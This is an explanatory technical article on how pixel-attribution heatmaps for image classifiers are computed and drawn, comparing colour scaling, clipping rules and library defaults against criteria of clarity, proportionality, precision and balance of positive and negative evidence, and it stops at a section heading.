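# What a heatmap of pixel attributions should satisfy: clarity, proportionality, precision and the balance of positive and negative evidence

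## How does a network's attribution become a picture?

A heatmap of pixel attributions shows how much each pixel of an image counted for or against one output of a neural network. An attribution method computes a signed number for every pixel, and a drawing routine then turns those numbers into colours. Developers use heatmaps to debug image classifiers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors could use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 attributions, too many to read one by one, so viewers will miss anything the drawing hides. A good heatmap makes strong relevance stand out from weak relevance and keeps colour in proportion to the numbers. It also lets a viewer recover the number at a given pixel and shows how the evidence for the output compares with the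 evidence against it.

### One image and its relevance values

Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a dog as an example. VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels, gives "greyhound" a probability of 35%, more than any other label. To explain that result, an attribution method starts from the network's score for "greyhound" and assigns each pixel p a number R_p, the pixel's relevance (or attribution). In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) interpret positive relevance as evidence that the class is present and negative relevance as evidence against it. A pixel with relevance near zero made little difference to the score.

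Relevance always refers to one output. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, shows a handwritten 3 that a network mistook for a 2. The left stroke of the digit counts in favour of the output "2" and against the output "3", so the relevance of its pixels changes sign depending on which output is being explained. Blank pixels can also be relevant. Bach and colleagues point out that part of the evidence for a handwritten 1 is the absence of the horizontal bar that would make it a 7.

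### How four methods compute relevance

One of the oldest methods uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. This differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, explain the difference with a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of w_p × x_p over all pixels. Pixel p contributes w_p × x_p, but the gradient is w_p regardless of the pixel's value. In their photograph of a scooter, a gradient-based map marks stretches of empty street because adding scooter-like shapes there would raise the score.

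Gradients can also miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, usually a black image, to the actual input x:

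R_p = (x_p − x′_p) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_p dα

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the relevance is 1, the full change in output. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to approximate it within 5%. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Alber obtained visibly different maps from black, grey and white baselines.

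Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, works backwards from the output. The output neuron's relevance is the score itself. At every layer, each neuron's relevance then flows to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i to neuron j, and z_j is the neuron's total, including its bias (a constant that the network adds whatever the input). Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −2, the bias adds 1, so that z_j is 3, and the neuron has relevance 6. The inputs receive 8 and −4, a total of 4, and the bias absorbs the remaining 2. Some of LRP's alternative rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. Samek and colleagues describe a setting of one such rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions, so it produces no negative relevance for a positive score.

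Grad-CAM stops earlier, usually at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It averages the gradient of the score over each feature map A^k to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted maps, and sets every negative value to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

A program then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. The result is soft patches with no negative values.

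These methods can disagree badly. On the greyhound photograph, the gradient map in *Saliency Maps* highlights the dog and some areas around a book in front of it, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. There is no ground truth for deciding which map is right, and no choice of colours can settle it, because the drawing only represents, faithfully or not, the numbers that a method has produced.

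### Conservation, and the totals of positive and negative relevance

Some methods guarantee that the relevance values add up to something meaningful. This property is conservation, or completeness in the literature on Integrated Gradients:

Σ_p R_p = f(x) − f(x_ref)

For Integrated Gradients, x_ref is the baseline image. The equation holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for the sum that replaces it, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and add steps if it doesn't match. LRP has no reference image, and its relevance values should add up to f(x) itself, except for the relevance absorbed by the biases and by the small stabilising constant that some rules add to the denominator. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM do not satisfy conservation.

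Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Conservation is not in dispute, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include it among the axioms they use in their new characterisations of the method.

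Conservation makes the relevance of any region a share of the output, so it can be stated as a percentage with a clear meaning, which it would otherwise lack. For a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed 46% of the prediction score to bonded pairs of atoms and −3% to all other pairs.

Three totals describe a whole map:

- The positive total P is the sum of all positive relevance.
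- The negative total N is the size of the sum of all negative relevance, so it is never below zero.
- The net sum is P − N, which is the same as Σ_p R_p.

Conservation fixes the net sum, P − N, but not P and N individually. Take a linear classifier whose score of 2 comes from two pixels that contribute +5 and −3. The obvious choice is to use these contributions as the relevance values, which gives P = 5 and N = 3. Dividing the score in proportion to the magnitudes 5 and 3 instead gives +1.25 and +0.75, with P = 2 and N = 0. Both versions add up to 2, so a viewer who knows only the net sum cannot tell whether the network has a great deal of contrary evidence or none. Bach and colleagues use a rule of the second sort as a counterexample because it satisfies conservation but gives every pixel the sign of the score, which is unrealistic for many problems. Samek and colleagues accordingly name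 the ratio between positive and negative scores as a further criterion for a good decomposition.

### The drawing steps

According to Alber, the usual steps are to reduce the colour channels to one value, project that value into a suitable range, and then apply a colour mapping. Splitting the middle step in two helps, as does adding the overlay that many displays use.

1. Reduce the channels. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so most methods return three relevance values there. The program either adds them up or takes a norm, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, which discards the sign.
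2. Choose a scale bound b, the magnitude of relevance that receives the strongest colour. A common choice is the largest magnitude in the image. With a smaller b, clipping occurs: every value beyond b gets the same strongest colour.
3. Apply a transfer function g to R_p / b, which after any clipping lies between −1 and 1. A linear g leaves the number as it is, while a curved one can strengthen weak values.
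4. Look up the result in a colour map C. A diverging map runs both ways from a neutral middle, for example from blue through white to red. A sequential map runs one way from weak to strong.
5. Lay the colours over the photograph, if the viewer needs to see what lies underneath. The program mixes the two images at some opacity, often around one half.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula:

colour at pixel p = C(g(R_p / b))

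For an early heatmap, Bach and colleagues divided all values by the largest magnitude, left g linear, and used the rainbow-like "jet" colour map, which shows zero in green, positive values in yellow and red, and negative values in blue. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, also scales relevance to the range from −1 to 1 and shows evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. The meaning of red can vary even within a paper. Sundararajan and colleagues show positive relevance in green and negative relevance in red for a photograph of a retina, but elsewhere they colour words with positive relevance red. Without a legend, a viewer can mistake positive evidence for negative, or the reverse.

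The formula assumes symmetric normalisation, a scale that runs from −b to +b so that zero always gets the neutral colour. Some programs instead stretch the scale from the lowest relevance in the image to the highest. They then map (R_p − min) / (max − min) to a colour, so the colour of zero depends on the other pixels in the image. Other displays use no colour map. For ordinary photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the image's pixels by their relevance, so that the relevant parts remain visible and the rest goes dark.

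### Four pixels, four pictures

A four-pixel map shows how much these choices matter. Its relevance values are +8, +2, −1 and −4, so P = 10, N = 5 and the net sum is 5. The percentages below give how far each pixel's colour is along the scale from white to the strongest shade, with a linear transfer function throughout.

| Drawing | +8 | +2 | −1 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue–white–red, b = 8 | red 100% | red 25% | blue 12.5% | blue 50% |
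| Blue–white–red, b = 2 | red 100% | red 100% | blue 50% | blue 100% |
| Blue–white–red, lowest to highest value | red 100% | white | blue 50% | blue 100% |
| White–blue, magnitudes only, b = 8 | blue 100% | blue 25% | blue 12.5% | blue 50% |

With b = 8, there is twice as much red as blue, which is correct because P is twice N. Lowering b to 2 makes the weak pixels easy to see, but +8 and +2 now look identical. Stretching the scale from −4 to +8 is worse, because the pixel with +2 turns white, as if it had no relevance, and a pixel with zero relevance would be a third of the way to full blue. Blue now exceeds red by 150 to 100, although the positive total is still twice the negative one. In the last picture, evidence against the class looks the same as evidence for it.

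### What software does by default

A user can draw a heatmap without making any of these decisions, because plotting functions come with default settings. The defaults differ between libraries.

By default, Captum, Meta's attribution library for the PyTorch framework, adds up the channels, takes the absolute value, and draws the result in shades of blue with no colour bar. It sets b by a rule that clips the few largest values, but on the four-pixel map this gives b = 8, so the default picture is the last row of the table. Users can choose to show signs instead, in which case positive relevance is green and negative relevance is red.

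Zennit, another PyTorch library, defaults to a blue–white–red map that runs from the lowest value to the highest, as in the third row. Its guide *Visualizing Results* warns that this combination gives "the illusion of a shifted center" and makes an attribution look mostly negative. The guide says symmetric normalisation is usually the best choice for signed values with a diverging map, but the user has to switch it on.

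According to its *Getting started*, the Julia package VisionHeatmaps.jl by default takes the norm over the channels and stretches a sequential colour map from the lowest result to the highest. The four-pixel map has a single channel, so the norm is the magnitude. The four pixels are at 100%, 14%, 0% and 43% of the scale, and the pixel with −1 gets the weakest colour. An earlier version added up the channels, centred the scale on zero and used a diverging colour map by default, much like the first row. Someone who updated the package and plotted the same array again would no longer see which values were negative, although neither the network nor the attribution had changed.

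## What should the picture get right?

A viewer can misunderstand an explanation even if the network and the attribution method are both sound. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives three possible causes: the network reasons differently from a person, the attribution method distorts what the network does, or the picture distorts the attribution numbers. Clarity, proportionality, precision and balance address only the third. No published work appears to propose these four criteria together, but researchers have stated them separately, in some cases outside AI.

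Each criterion compares colours with numbers, so a developer can test it. To measure how strong a colour looks, let D(r) be the visible difference between the colour a heatmap gives to relevance r and the colour it gives to zero. Standard colour-difference formulas estimate D(r) from the screen colours. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that how well a colour map separates values depends on the data, so the tests should be run on the actual heatmap rather than once on the colour map.

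### Clarity

A heatmap is clear if strong relevance looks different from relevance near zero. People mostly use heatmaps to find the places that mattered, and they will miss any that look blank.

The test starts with a threshold for D, below which a viewer would see no colour. The developer then calculates two numbers. The first is coverage, the share of the total relevance magnitude (P + N) that lies in visibly coloured pixels, which should be high. The second is the share of near-zero pixels, say those below 1% of the largest magnitude, that are visibly coloured, which should be low. The second number is needed because a program could reach 100% coverage by colouring every pixel.

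In the four-pixel map of +8, +2, −1 and −4, stretching the colours from the lowest value to the highest hides the +2 pixel, so coverage is 13/15, or 87%.

Some heatmaps are almost blank. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM's values were often so close to zero that normalising them became unreliable. Programs commonly add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁷ and the largest relevance is only 10⁻⁸, the strongest pixel reaches just 9% of the scale. The paper defines a "dark heatmap" as one whose maximum intensity is less than half of the possible range. This check is quick but weak, because a heatmap with a single bright pixel passes it.

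The opposite failure is a heatmap with colour everywhere. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and the values from two LRP variants formed a bell shape around 0.5. The pixels near 0.5 probably had almost no relevance, but a sequential colour map would give them all a medium-strong colour.

Database researchers have a similar requirement, which *A Data Aggregation Visualization System supported by Processing-in-Memory* (2025) calls "focus". The paper describes a system for drawing large tables as images. Scaling the colours to the largest cell value would dim many other cells, so the system gives the strongest colour to any cell with at least twice its expected value.

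### Proportionality

Twice the relevance should look twice as intense, and equal amounts of evidence for and against should look equally intense:

D(2r) = 2 × D(r) and D(−r) = D(r)

When conservation holds, a viewer who compares two regions by eye is comparing their shares of the output, so disproportionate colours will mislead the viewer. A developer can test a heatmap by comparing the values of D for pairs of pixels whose relevance differs by a factor of two, and for pairs whose relevance has equal magnitude but opposite signs. Raw screen values are unsuitable for this test because people do not perceive brightness linearly.

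Scaling the two signs separately breaks the second equation. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues describe a transformation of this kind, with positive values in green and negative values in red. If each colour has its own maximum, +8 in the four-pixel map becomes full green and −4 becomes full red, while +2 and −1 both reach 25%. Pixels of the same colour stay in proportion to each other, but every comparison between green and red is wrong by a factor of two.

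### Precision

The colour of a pixel should show that pixel's own relevance, and a viewer should be able to read the value from the colour. This matters most for small features. A doctor looking for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, needs to know which spot influenced the prediction and roughly how much.

The first test changes one number in the relevance array, keeps the scale bound b fixed, and redraws the heatmap. No other pixel should change colour. The second test uses the legend to convert a sample of colours back into numbers and compares these with the stored values, so a heatmap without a legend fails it.

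Blurring fails the redrawing test because each colour then mixes the relevance of many neighbouring pixels, and the picture no longer shows the relevance of any one pixel. *Visualization Methods*, the documentation of TruLens, a library for explaining networks, describes a drawing function that applies a Gaussian blur with a radius of 5 by default. According to the documentation, this can help viewers focus on regions instead of specific pixels, which may well be what a user wants.

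A viewer should be able to read attribution values from a heatmap, and clipping at both ends prevents this for the clipped pixels. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips its heatmaps by setting all values below the 80th percentile to one number and all values above the 99th to another. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 40,100 pixels then share the weakest colour and about 500 share the strongest. A viewer can recover the values of at most the remaining 19%.

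A third way to lose precision is to let the photograph affect the colour. For cluttered scenes, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) suggests rescaling or clipping the relevance to between 0 and 1, then multiplying the photograph by the resulting heatmap. A black pixel has the value 0, so it stays black however relevant it is.

### Balance

A viewer should be able to see the relative sizes of the positive total P and the negative total N, which the net sum alone doesn't show.

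A simple test is to add up D over the positive pixels and over the negative pixels, then compare the ratio of the two sums with P/N. The separately scaled four-pixel map fails because its green and red each add up to 125%, as if the evidence were evenly split, although P is 10 and N is 5. A proportional heatmap passes automatically, but its viewer still has to add up thousands of pixels by eye. A stricter test would be to ask people to estimate P/N from the picture.

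Positive and negative attributions are hard to tell apart when they lie close together. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) shows heatmaps from several older methods in which the two overlap and appear purple. The paper presents this as a weakness of those methods to support its own. But each pixel's relevance has only one sign, so the purple comes at least partly from drawing red and blue side by side at a very small scale.

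Many displays don't show which pixels have negative attributions. The explanation library from Seldon, a machine-learning company, draws absolute values by default, and the TruLens function draws only positive ones. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, handles this better by detecting signed values and, by default, giving them a diverging palette centred on zero.

Dropping the sign is reasonable in some cases. *SmoothGrad* (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures of gradients on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its explanation is that the sign of a gradient depends on context. A ball would have a negative gradient if it is darker than its background and a positive one if it is lighter. The sign here is not evidence for or against the class, so there is no balance of evidence to show. The argument does not apply to methods such as LRP, whose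 signs do indicate evidence for or against the class.

The balance of positive and negative evidence also depends on the attribution method, because a heatmap's colours cannot show effects that have already cancelled out. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains that this can happen while a method is still computing the attributions, and that some methods treat positive and negative effects separately for this reason.

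### The closest published list

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues propose four principles. They take one, graphical integrity, from Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, and describe another, coverage, as their own addition.

| Principle | Requirement | Counterpart among the four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical integrity | The picture keeps the true proportions of the numbers, and the two signs look different | Proportionality |
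| Coverage | A large fraction of the important features is visible | Part of clarity |
| Morphological clarity | Features have a clear form, without noise | None |
| Layer separation | The photograph and the attributions are both visible | None |

Morphological clarity differs from clarity in the sense used here, and achieving it can damage precision. The paper uses two standard image-processing operations for it. "Closing" fills small holes, which colours pixels that had little or no relevance. "Opening" removes small stray features, which hides pixels that did have relevance. A network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, and tidying the picture would then misrepresent what the network uses. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest making the operations a separate setting.

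Layer separation concerns whether the photograph is still visible under the heatmap, which the four criteria mostly don't address. The requirement is sensible because people often want to check the image themselves. One of the paper's solutions is to draw only outlines around the regions with the most attribution. This keeps the photograph visible but doesn't show how relevance varies inside each outline.

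The larger difference is over negative evidence. The paper says positive and negative attributions should look different, because without the sign, explanations of two very different networks can look alike. It does not ask that the totals be visible, and it recommends showing experts both signs at first, then suppressing the negative values if they are mostly redundant. The paper reports that negative pixels often lie beside positive ones in the same feature, probably because the network detects edges, and suggests that showing both only adds to the viewer's work.

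Removing negative values from the heatmap seems to reduce clutter, but those values don't seem redundant. Suppose the pixels along one edge have positive relevance totaling 5 and negative relevance totaling −4. The edge's net contribution is 1, but without the negative values it looks like 5. Another feature with positive relevance totaling 3 and no negative relevance would look weaker than the edge, even though it contributed three times as much.

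### A good display of bad numbers

Much of the literature uses "heatmap" for both the array of numbers and the picture, which makes it easy to confuse the quality of one with that of the other. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), for example, calls a heatmap "positive" if none of its values is below zero. A method that produces only positive heatmaps always gives N = 0, so the absence of blue in the picture is due to the method rather than the display.

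Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ask directly what makes a good heatmap. Their answer is a deletion test:

1. Rank the regions of the image by relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant region, a square of 9 by 9 pixels, with random values, and record how far the network's score falls.
3. Continue down the ranking, for 100 regions in their experiments, and average the falls.

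A larger average means that the method found the regions the network depends on. The calculation uses only the order of the relevance values. If four regions have relevance 8, 2, −1 and −4, replacing the 8 with 800 doesn't change the result, although it would make the other three regions almost invisible in a heatmap with a linear scale. Samek, Binder and colleagues deliberately set human perception aside because they wanted to know what was relevant to the classifier.

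They do use one auxiliary measure that involves the picture, which is the heatmap's complexity. They prefer low complexity and measure it partly by the size of the compressed image file. On ImageNet photographs, LRP heatmaps averaged 154 kilobytes in one file format, compared with 177 for gradient-based maps. But a blank heatmap would compress best, so a small file is no evidence of a clear display.

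"Proportionality" also has an established meaning that has nothing to do with colour. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, use it for the relation between attribution scores and the network's output. In one version of their measure, they take pixels from the top of the ranking until these hold some share of the total positive score, and pixels from the bottom until these hold the same share. They then remove each group separately. If the scores are proportional, both removals should change the output equally:

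error = |f(image without the top group) − f(image without the bottom group)|

One of their examples shows why ranking the inputs correctly is not enough. For the network f = 2x₁ + x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, scores of 2 and 1 are proportional to the inputs' contributions. Scores of 9 and 1 give the same ranking but greatly exaggerate the first input.

Either kind of proportionality can hold without the other. If a method gives proportional scores of 2 and 1, clipping with b = 1 draws both in the same colour and hides the difference. If it gives disproportionate scores of 9 and 1, a linear scale still displays them accurately. Grad-CAM, for example, did poorly on one of the proportionality measures, and Wang and colleagues point out that enlarging its coarse grid doesn't guarantee proportional scores for individual pixels. A precise display of the enlarged grid would pass every test above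 and still show detail that the method never computed.

### The viewer's side

The four criteria describe how the picture relates to the numbers. How it relates to the person looking at it is the subject of CUE, a model of how people understand explanations that Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, propose. The model links three properties of an explanation to three mental processes:

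- Legibility supports perception. A heatmap in strong red and blue with sharp boundaries is legible, while overlapping pastel shades are not.
- Readability supports comprehension, the step from seeing the parts to grasping what they convey. The paper's example is a decision tree, which is readable with up to five layers and overwhelming with more than 20 branches.
- Interpretability supports interpretation, where the viewer works out why the model gave its output.

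The viewer's goals and knowledge also matter. In the paper's example, a network recognises a tench (a freshwater fish), and a large red region in the middle of the heatmap draws the viewer's attention. To interpret it, the viewer has to know what red means in a heatmap, and then something about the network, the data and the attribution method.

Clarity overlaps with legibility, but none of the three CUE properties involves checking a colour against the number it represents. A heatmap with strong colours and sharp boundaries would be legible even if it showed −4 as intensely as +8. A heatmap could also pass all four tests and still mislead someone who takes blue to mean "unimportant". If D comes from a standard formula, the tests also assume typical colour vision. This is a limitation, and Labarta and colleagues were right to include people with visual impairments in their experiment.

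Researchers know fairly little about how visual design influences the way people perceive explanations. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) calls this influence "poorly understood". *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies with heatmaps, discusses only two studies that varied how the maps were drawn.

### When people trust the wrong picture

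Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues judge a display by how accurate the person and the network are when they work together. They describe two ways a poor display can lower that accuracy, one of which is clutter. People may start to ignore a cluttered picture, which research on automation calls disuse, and the network's evidence is then wasted even when it is correct.

The other danger, misuse, is that a designer could highlight only the features that experts already consider important. The experts would probably like the result, but it would reinforce their confirmation bias and hide the cases where the network reached its answer in another way. This is also a reason to be careful with experiments that measure which picture people prefer, such as the 2019 paper's study with eye doctors.

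One of the paper's retinal images shows what such a designer might remove. The network had correctly detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The heatmap highlighted signs of the disease, but also a notch at the edge of the image, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suggest that some camera makes may have produced a disproportionate number of the images with certain forms of the disease, so that the network learned to use the notch as a clue. A heatmap tuned to what doctors expect would have left out the notch, and the developers would have had one less chance to find the problem in their data.

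## How can strong relevance be told apart from near-zero relevance?

A linear scale that runs up to the largest magnitude works well for the four-pixel map, where that magnitude is only eight times the smallest. In a real map, a few pixels usually have far more relevance than the others, so a faithful linear picture is mostly blank. Developers can lower the scale bound b, set small values to zero, or tidy up the remaining shapes, but all of these changes can hide relevance or show relevance that isn't there.

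### The long tail

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues show the problem with a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. They computed Integrated Gradients for the label "fireboat" and drew the positive relevance on a linear scale. The resulting heatmap highlights the water jets on the left, but not the jets on the right or the boat. It looks much like a heatmap of only the 500 most relevant pixels, which account for 7.7% of the total magnitude.

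The pattern also appears in other photographs and with other methods. The paper tested Gradient × Image, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. Across 63 images, it took about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels to reach 80% of the magnitude. On average, each of those pixels had more than 20 times the relevance of a pixel outside the group. Most of them would still look blank, because the top few hundred set the scale.

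For example, when the fireboat's positive pixels are ranked from most to least relevant, the first has about 25 times the relevance of the one that brings the running total to 75%. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the first pixel gets 255 and the other gets about 10, which is indistinguishable from black according to the paper.

*SmoothGrad* reports that plain gradients also have a few values far above the average, which can ruin a colour scale. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that such values can also distort a numerical score. It considered scoring attribution methods by the share of relevance inside a box around the object, but plain gradients came out best for one network, ResNet-50, because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. The paper therefore counts how many of the top-ranked pixels lie inside the box.

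In *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification*, the values from gradients, Grad-CAM and Deep Taylor (a relative of LRP) also cluster near zero. The values from the paper's two LRP variants form a bell shape, but they could still have a long tail, because the rescaling probably moved their near-zero values to the middle of the range.

### Clipping a fixed share of the pixels

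The simplest remedy is to choose b so that a small percentage of pixels exceeds it:

1. Sort the magnitudes |R_p| of all pixels.
2. Set b to the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the pixels do not exceed.
3. Replace values above b with b, and values below −b with −b.
4. Divide everything by b.

*SmoothGrad* found in 2017 that clipping at the 99th percentile was sufficient. SignXAI, an attribution library, has a function that follows these steps. Zennit does not clip by default, but users can set the limits of the scale by hand.

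For the fireboat, clipping at the 99th percentile cuts the ratio from 25 to about 5. The pixel that completes the 75% now has a brightness of about 50, which is visible. But the top 1% of pixels all look the same, even though some have up to five times the relevance of others, because b is a fifth of the largest relevance. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues accept this loss because clipping affects few pixels and makes three quarters of the relevance visible. That seems right if the viewer wants to know where the evidence is, but not if they want to know which of two bright spots matters more.

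The result also depends on which values go into the ranking. *LibraGrad* (2024), which explains vision transformers, sets negative values to zero before computing the 99th percentile. The zeros still count, so if half of the values were negative, clipping 1% of all values would clip 2% of the positive ones. *LibraGrad* also computes the percentile before enlarging the map, when each image patch has only one value, so on a grid of 16 by 16 patches the rule would clip three patches.

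Scaling by a percentile fails on very sparse maps. If more than 99% of the pixels have a relevance of exactly zero, the 99th percentile is also zero, and the program cannot divide by it. SignXAI's function then returns the original numbers unscaled, so the colours depend on the units of the network's output.

### Clipping a fixed share of the relevance

Captum limits how much relevance it clips instead of how many pixels. Its source code does the following:

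1. Sort the magnitudes from smallest to largest and keep a running total.
2. Set b to the value at which the running total first reaches 98% of the whole.
3. Divide by b and clip the result to between −1 and 1.

The pixels above b then account for at most 2% of the total magnitude. The user can change this share with the `outlier_perc` setting, which is easy to mistake for a percentage of pixels. In the fireboat image, the top 500 pixels account for 7.7% of the magnitude, so the top 130 must account for at least 2%. Captum's default would therefore clip no more than about 130 pixels, whereas clipping 2% of the pixels would affect about 20,000.

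A made-up map of 1,000 pixels, all with positive relevance, shows when this matters. Its total is 980.

| Number of pixels | Relevance of each | Share of total | Colour with b = 100 | Colour with b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 20 | 39% | 20% | 100% |
| 80 | 4 | 33% | 4% | 20% |
| 900 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.2% | 1% |

The 99th percentile is 20, but Captum's rule gives b = 100 because the strongest pixel has 10% of the total, so the running total cannot reach 98% without it. If viewers can't see colours below 5% of the scale, coverage is 49% with Captum's bound and 82% with the percentile.

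Captum's default clips nothing when a single pixel holds more than 2% of the magnitude, so it helps least with the maps that have the most extreme outliers. A user can fix this map by raising `outlier_perc` to 11, which gives b = 20, but only if they know about the problem.

### A bound based on an average

A program can also calculate b from a moment of the relevance values, which is an average of their magnitudes raised to some power m:

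b = c × (mean of |R_p|^m)^(1/m)

With m = 1, b is a multiple of the average magnitude. Larger values of m give more weight to the strongest pixels, and as m grows, b approaches c times the maximum magnitude. Unlike a percentile, this bound is zero only if the entire map is zero, so it works for sparse maps.

Its weakness is that the amount of clipping depends on image size. With m = 3 and c = 10, if one pixel has nearly all the relevance, b is 27% of the largest value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 10% in an image of a million pixels. With these settings, the rule can never clip anything in an image of 1,000 pixels or fewer, such as a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. A developer who uses such a rule should count the clipped pixels afterwards, because the formula limits neither their number nor their share of the relevance.

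People who copy plotting code may never see the rule that sets the scale bound b. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, teaches LRP with a photograph of a castle and draws the heatmaps with a helper function that takes the relevance values and a picture size, but no scale bound. In the castle heatmap, a traffic sign and a roof appear in blue as evidence against "castle". Any scaling that affects how strong such areas look happens inside the function.

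### One bound for several maps

If a program calculates the bound b separately for each map, the strongest pixels in every map usually get full colour, even when all the relevance values are near zero. Captum divides by b however small it is, but warns that the results "may be misleading" when b is below 0.00001. Telling strong relevance from weak across several images therefore requires using the same b for every map.

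In *Expresso-AI*, Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026) study a network that estimates the severity of a person's depression from video of the face. They computed relevance with DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. A clip has 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, which gives 200,704 relevance values after summing over the colour channels. They set the heatmap's scale with a 98% cumulative rule like Captum's, but applied it to the whole clip, so a frame with little relevance looks dim beside one with a lot.

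Moreno and colleagues report that scaling over the whole clip produced very smooth maps. A common bound only changes each frame's brightness and which values are clipped, so the smoothness probably has another cause, such as the video network. The maps were still useful for finding a fault. Headsets and microphones had high relevance, probably because people who wore them in the training videos were more likely to have a depressive label.

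*Feature Accentuation* (2024) similarly calculates its percentiles over a whole set of maps. With a common bound, a weak map may look blank. That is correct for comparing it with the others, but it doesn't help someone find its strongest pixels.

### Setting small values to zero

Lowering b brightens everything, including thousands of specks that nobody wants to look at. Many programs therefore also remove values below a lower threshold t. They can leave the surviving values as they are, or they can restart the scale at t, as *Feature Accentuation* does:

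intensity = 0 if R ≤ t, (R − t) / (b − t) if t < R < b, and 1 if R ≥ b

Restarting the intensity scale from zero at the threshold avoids a sudden jump there but changes the proportions. With a threshold of t = 1 and full intensity at b = 5, a relevance of 2 gets 25% of the full intensity and a relevance of 4 gets 75%, which is three times the intensity for twice the relevance.

For retinal photographs, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues set values below the 30th percentile to zero and clipped values above the 95th. In one eye with severe diabetic retinopathy, the clipped picture highlighted many microaneurysms and haemorrhages that the linear picture missed, particularly at the lower right. However, the doctors in the paper's experiment preferred the linear version about twice as often, so more coverage is not always better.

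A percentile is a strange choice for a lower threshold because it fixes the size of the coloured area in advance. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* uses the 80th percentile, so about 20% of the image is coloured regardless of what the network computed. If the relevant object fills 5% of the image, at least three quarters of the coloured area is background. If it fills half the image, at least 60% of the object is left uncoloured. The paper judges attribution methods partly by whether their maps show a clear shape on the object, and the threshold affects that judgement.

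"Percentile" doesn't always refer to a percentage of pixels. *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020) provides drawing code with a setting called `clip_below_percentile`, which defaults to 70 in one function. At that setting, the function keeps pixels from strongest to weakest until they hold 30% of the total relevance. In the map of 1,000 pixels, this keeps 20 pixels, whereas keeping the top 30% of pixels would leave 300. The same function draws the weakest remaining pixels at 20% of full colour, which keeps them visible, but the main drawing routine overrides this and lets them fade to nothing.

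Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification* suggests a lower limit of 70 and an upper limit of 99.9 for Integrated Gradients. The API reference hosted by Deno gives a default lower limit of 62. Google's guide calls these limits percentiles but doesn't explain whether they are percentiles of the pixel count or of total relevance, and in a long-tailed map the two would produce very different heatmaps. It also says the upper limit excludes stronger attributions from the highlighted areas. Literally, that would erase the most relevant pixels, but the software presumably caps their values at the limit instead.

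### When small values matter together

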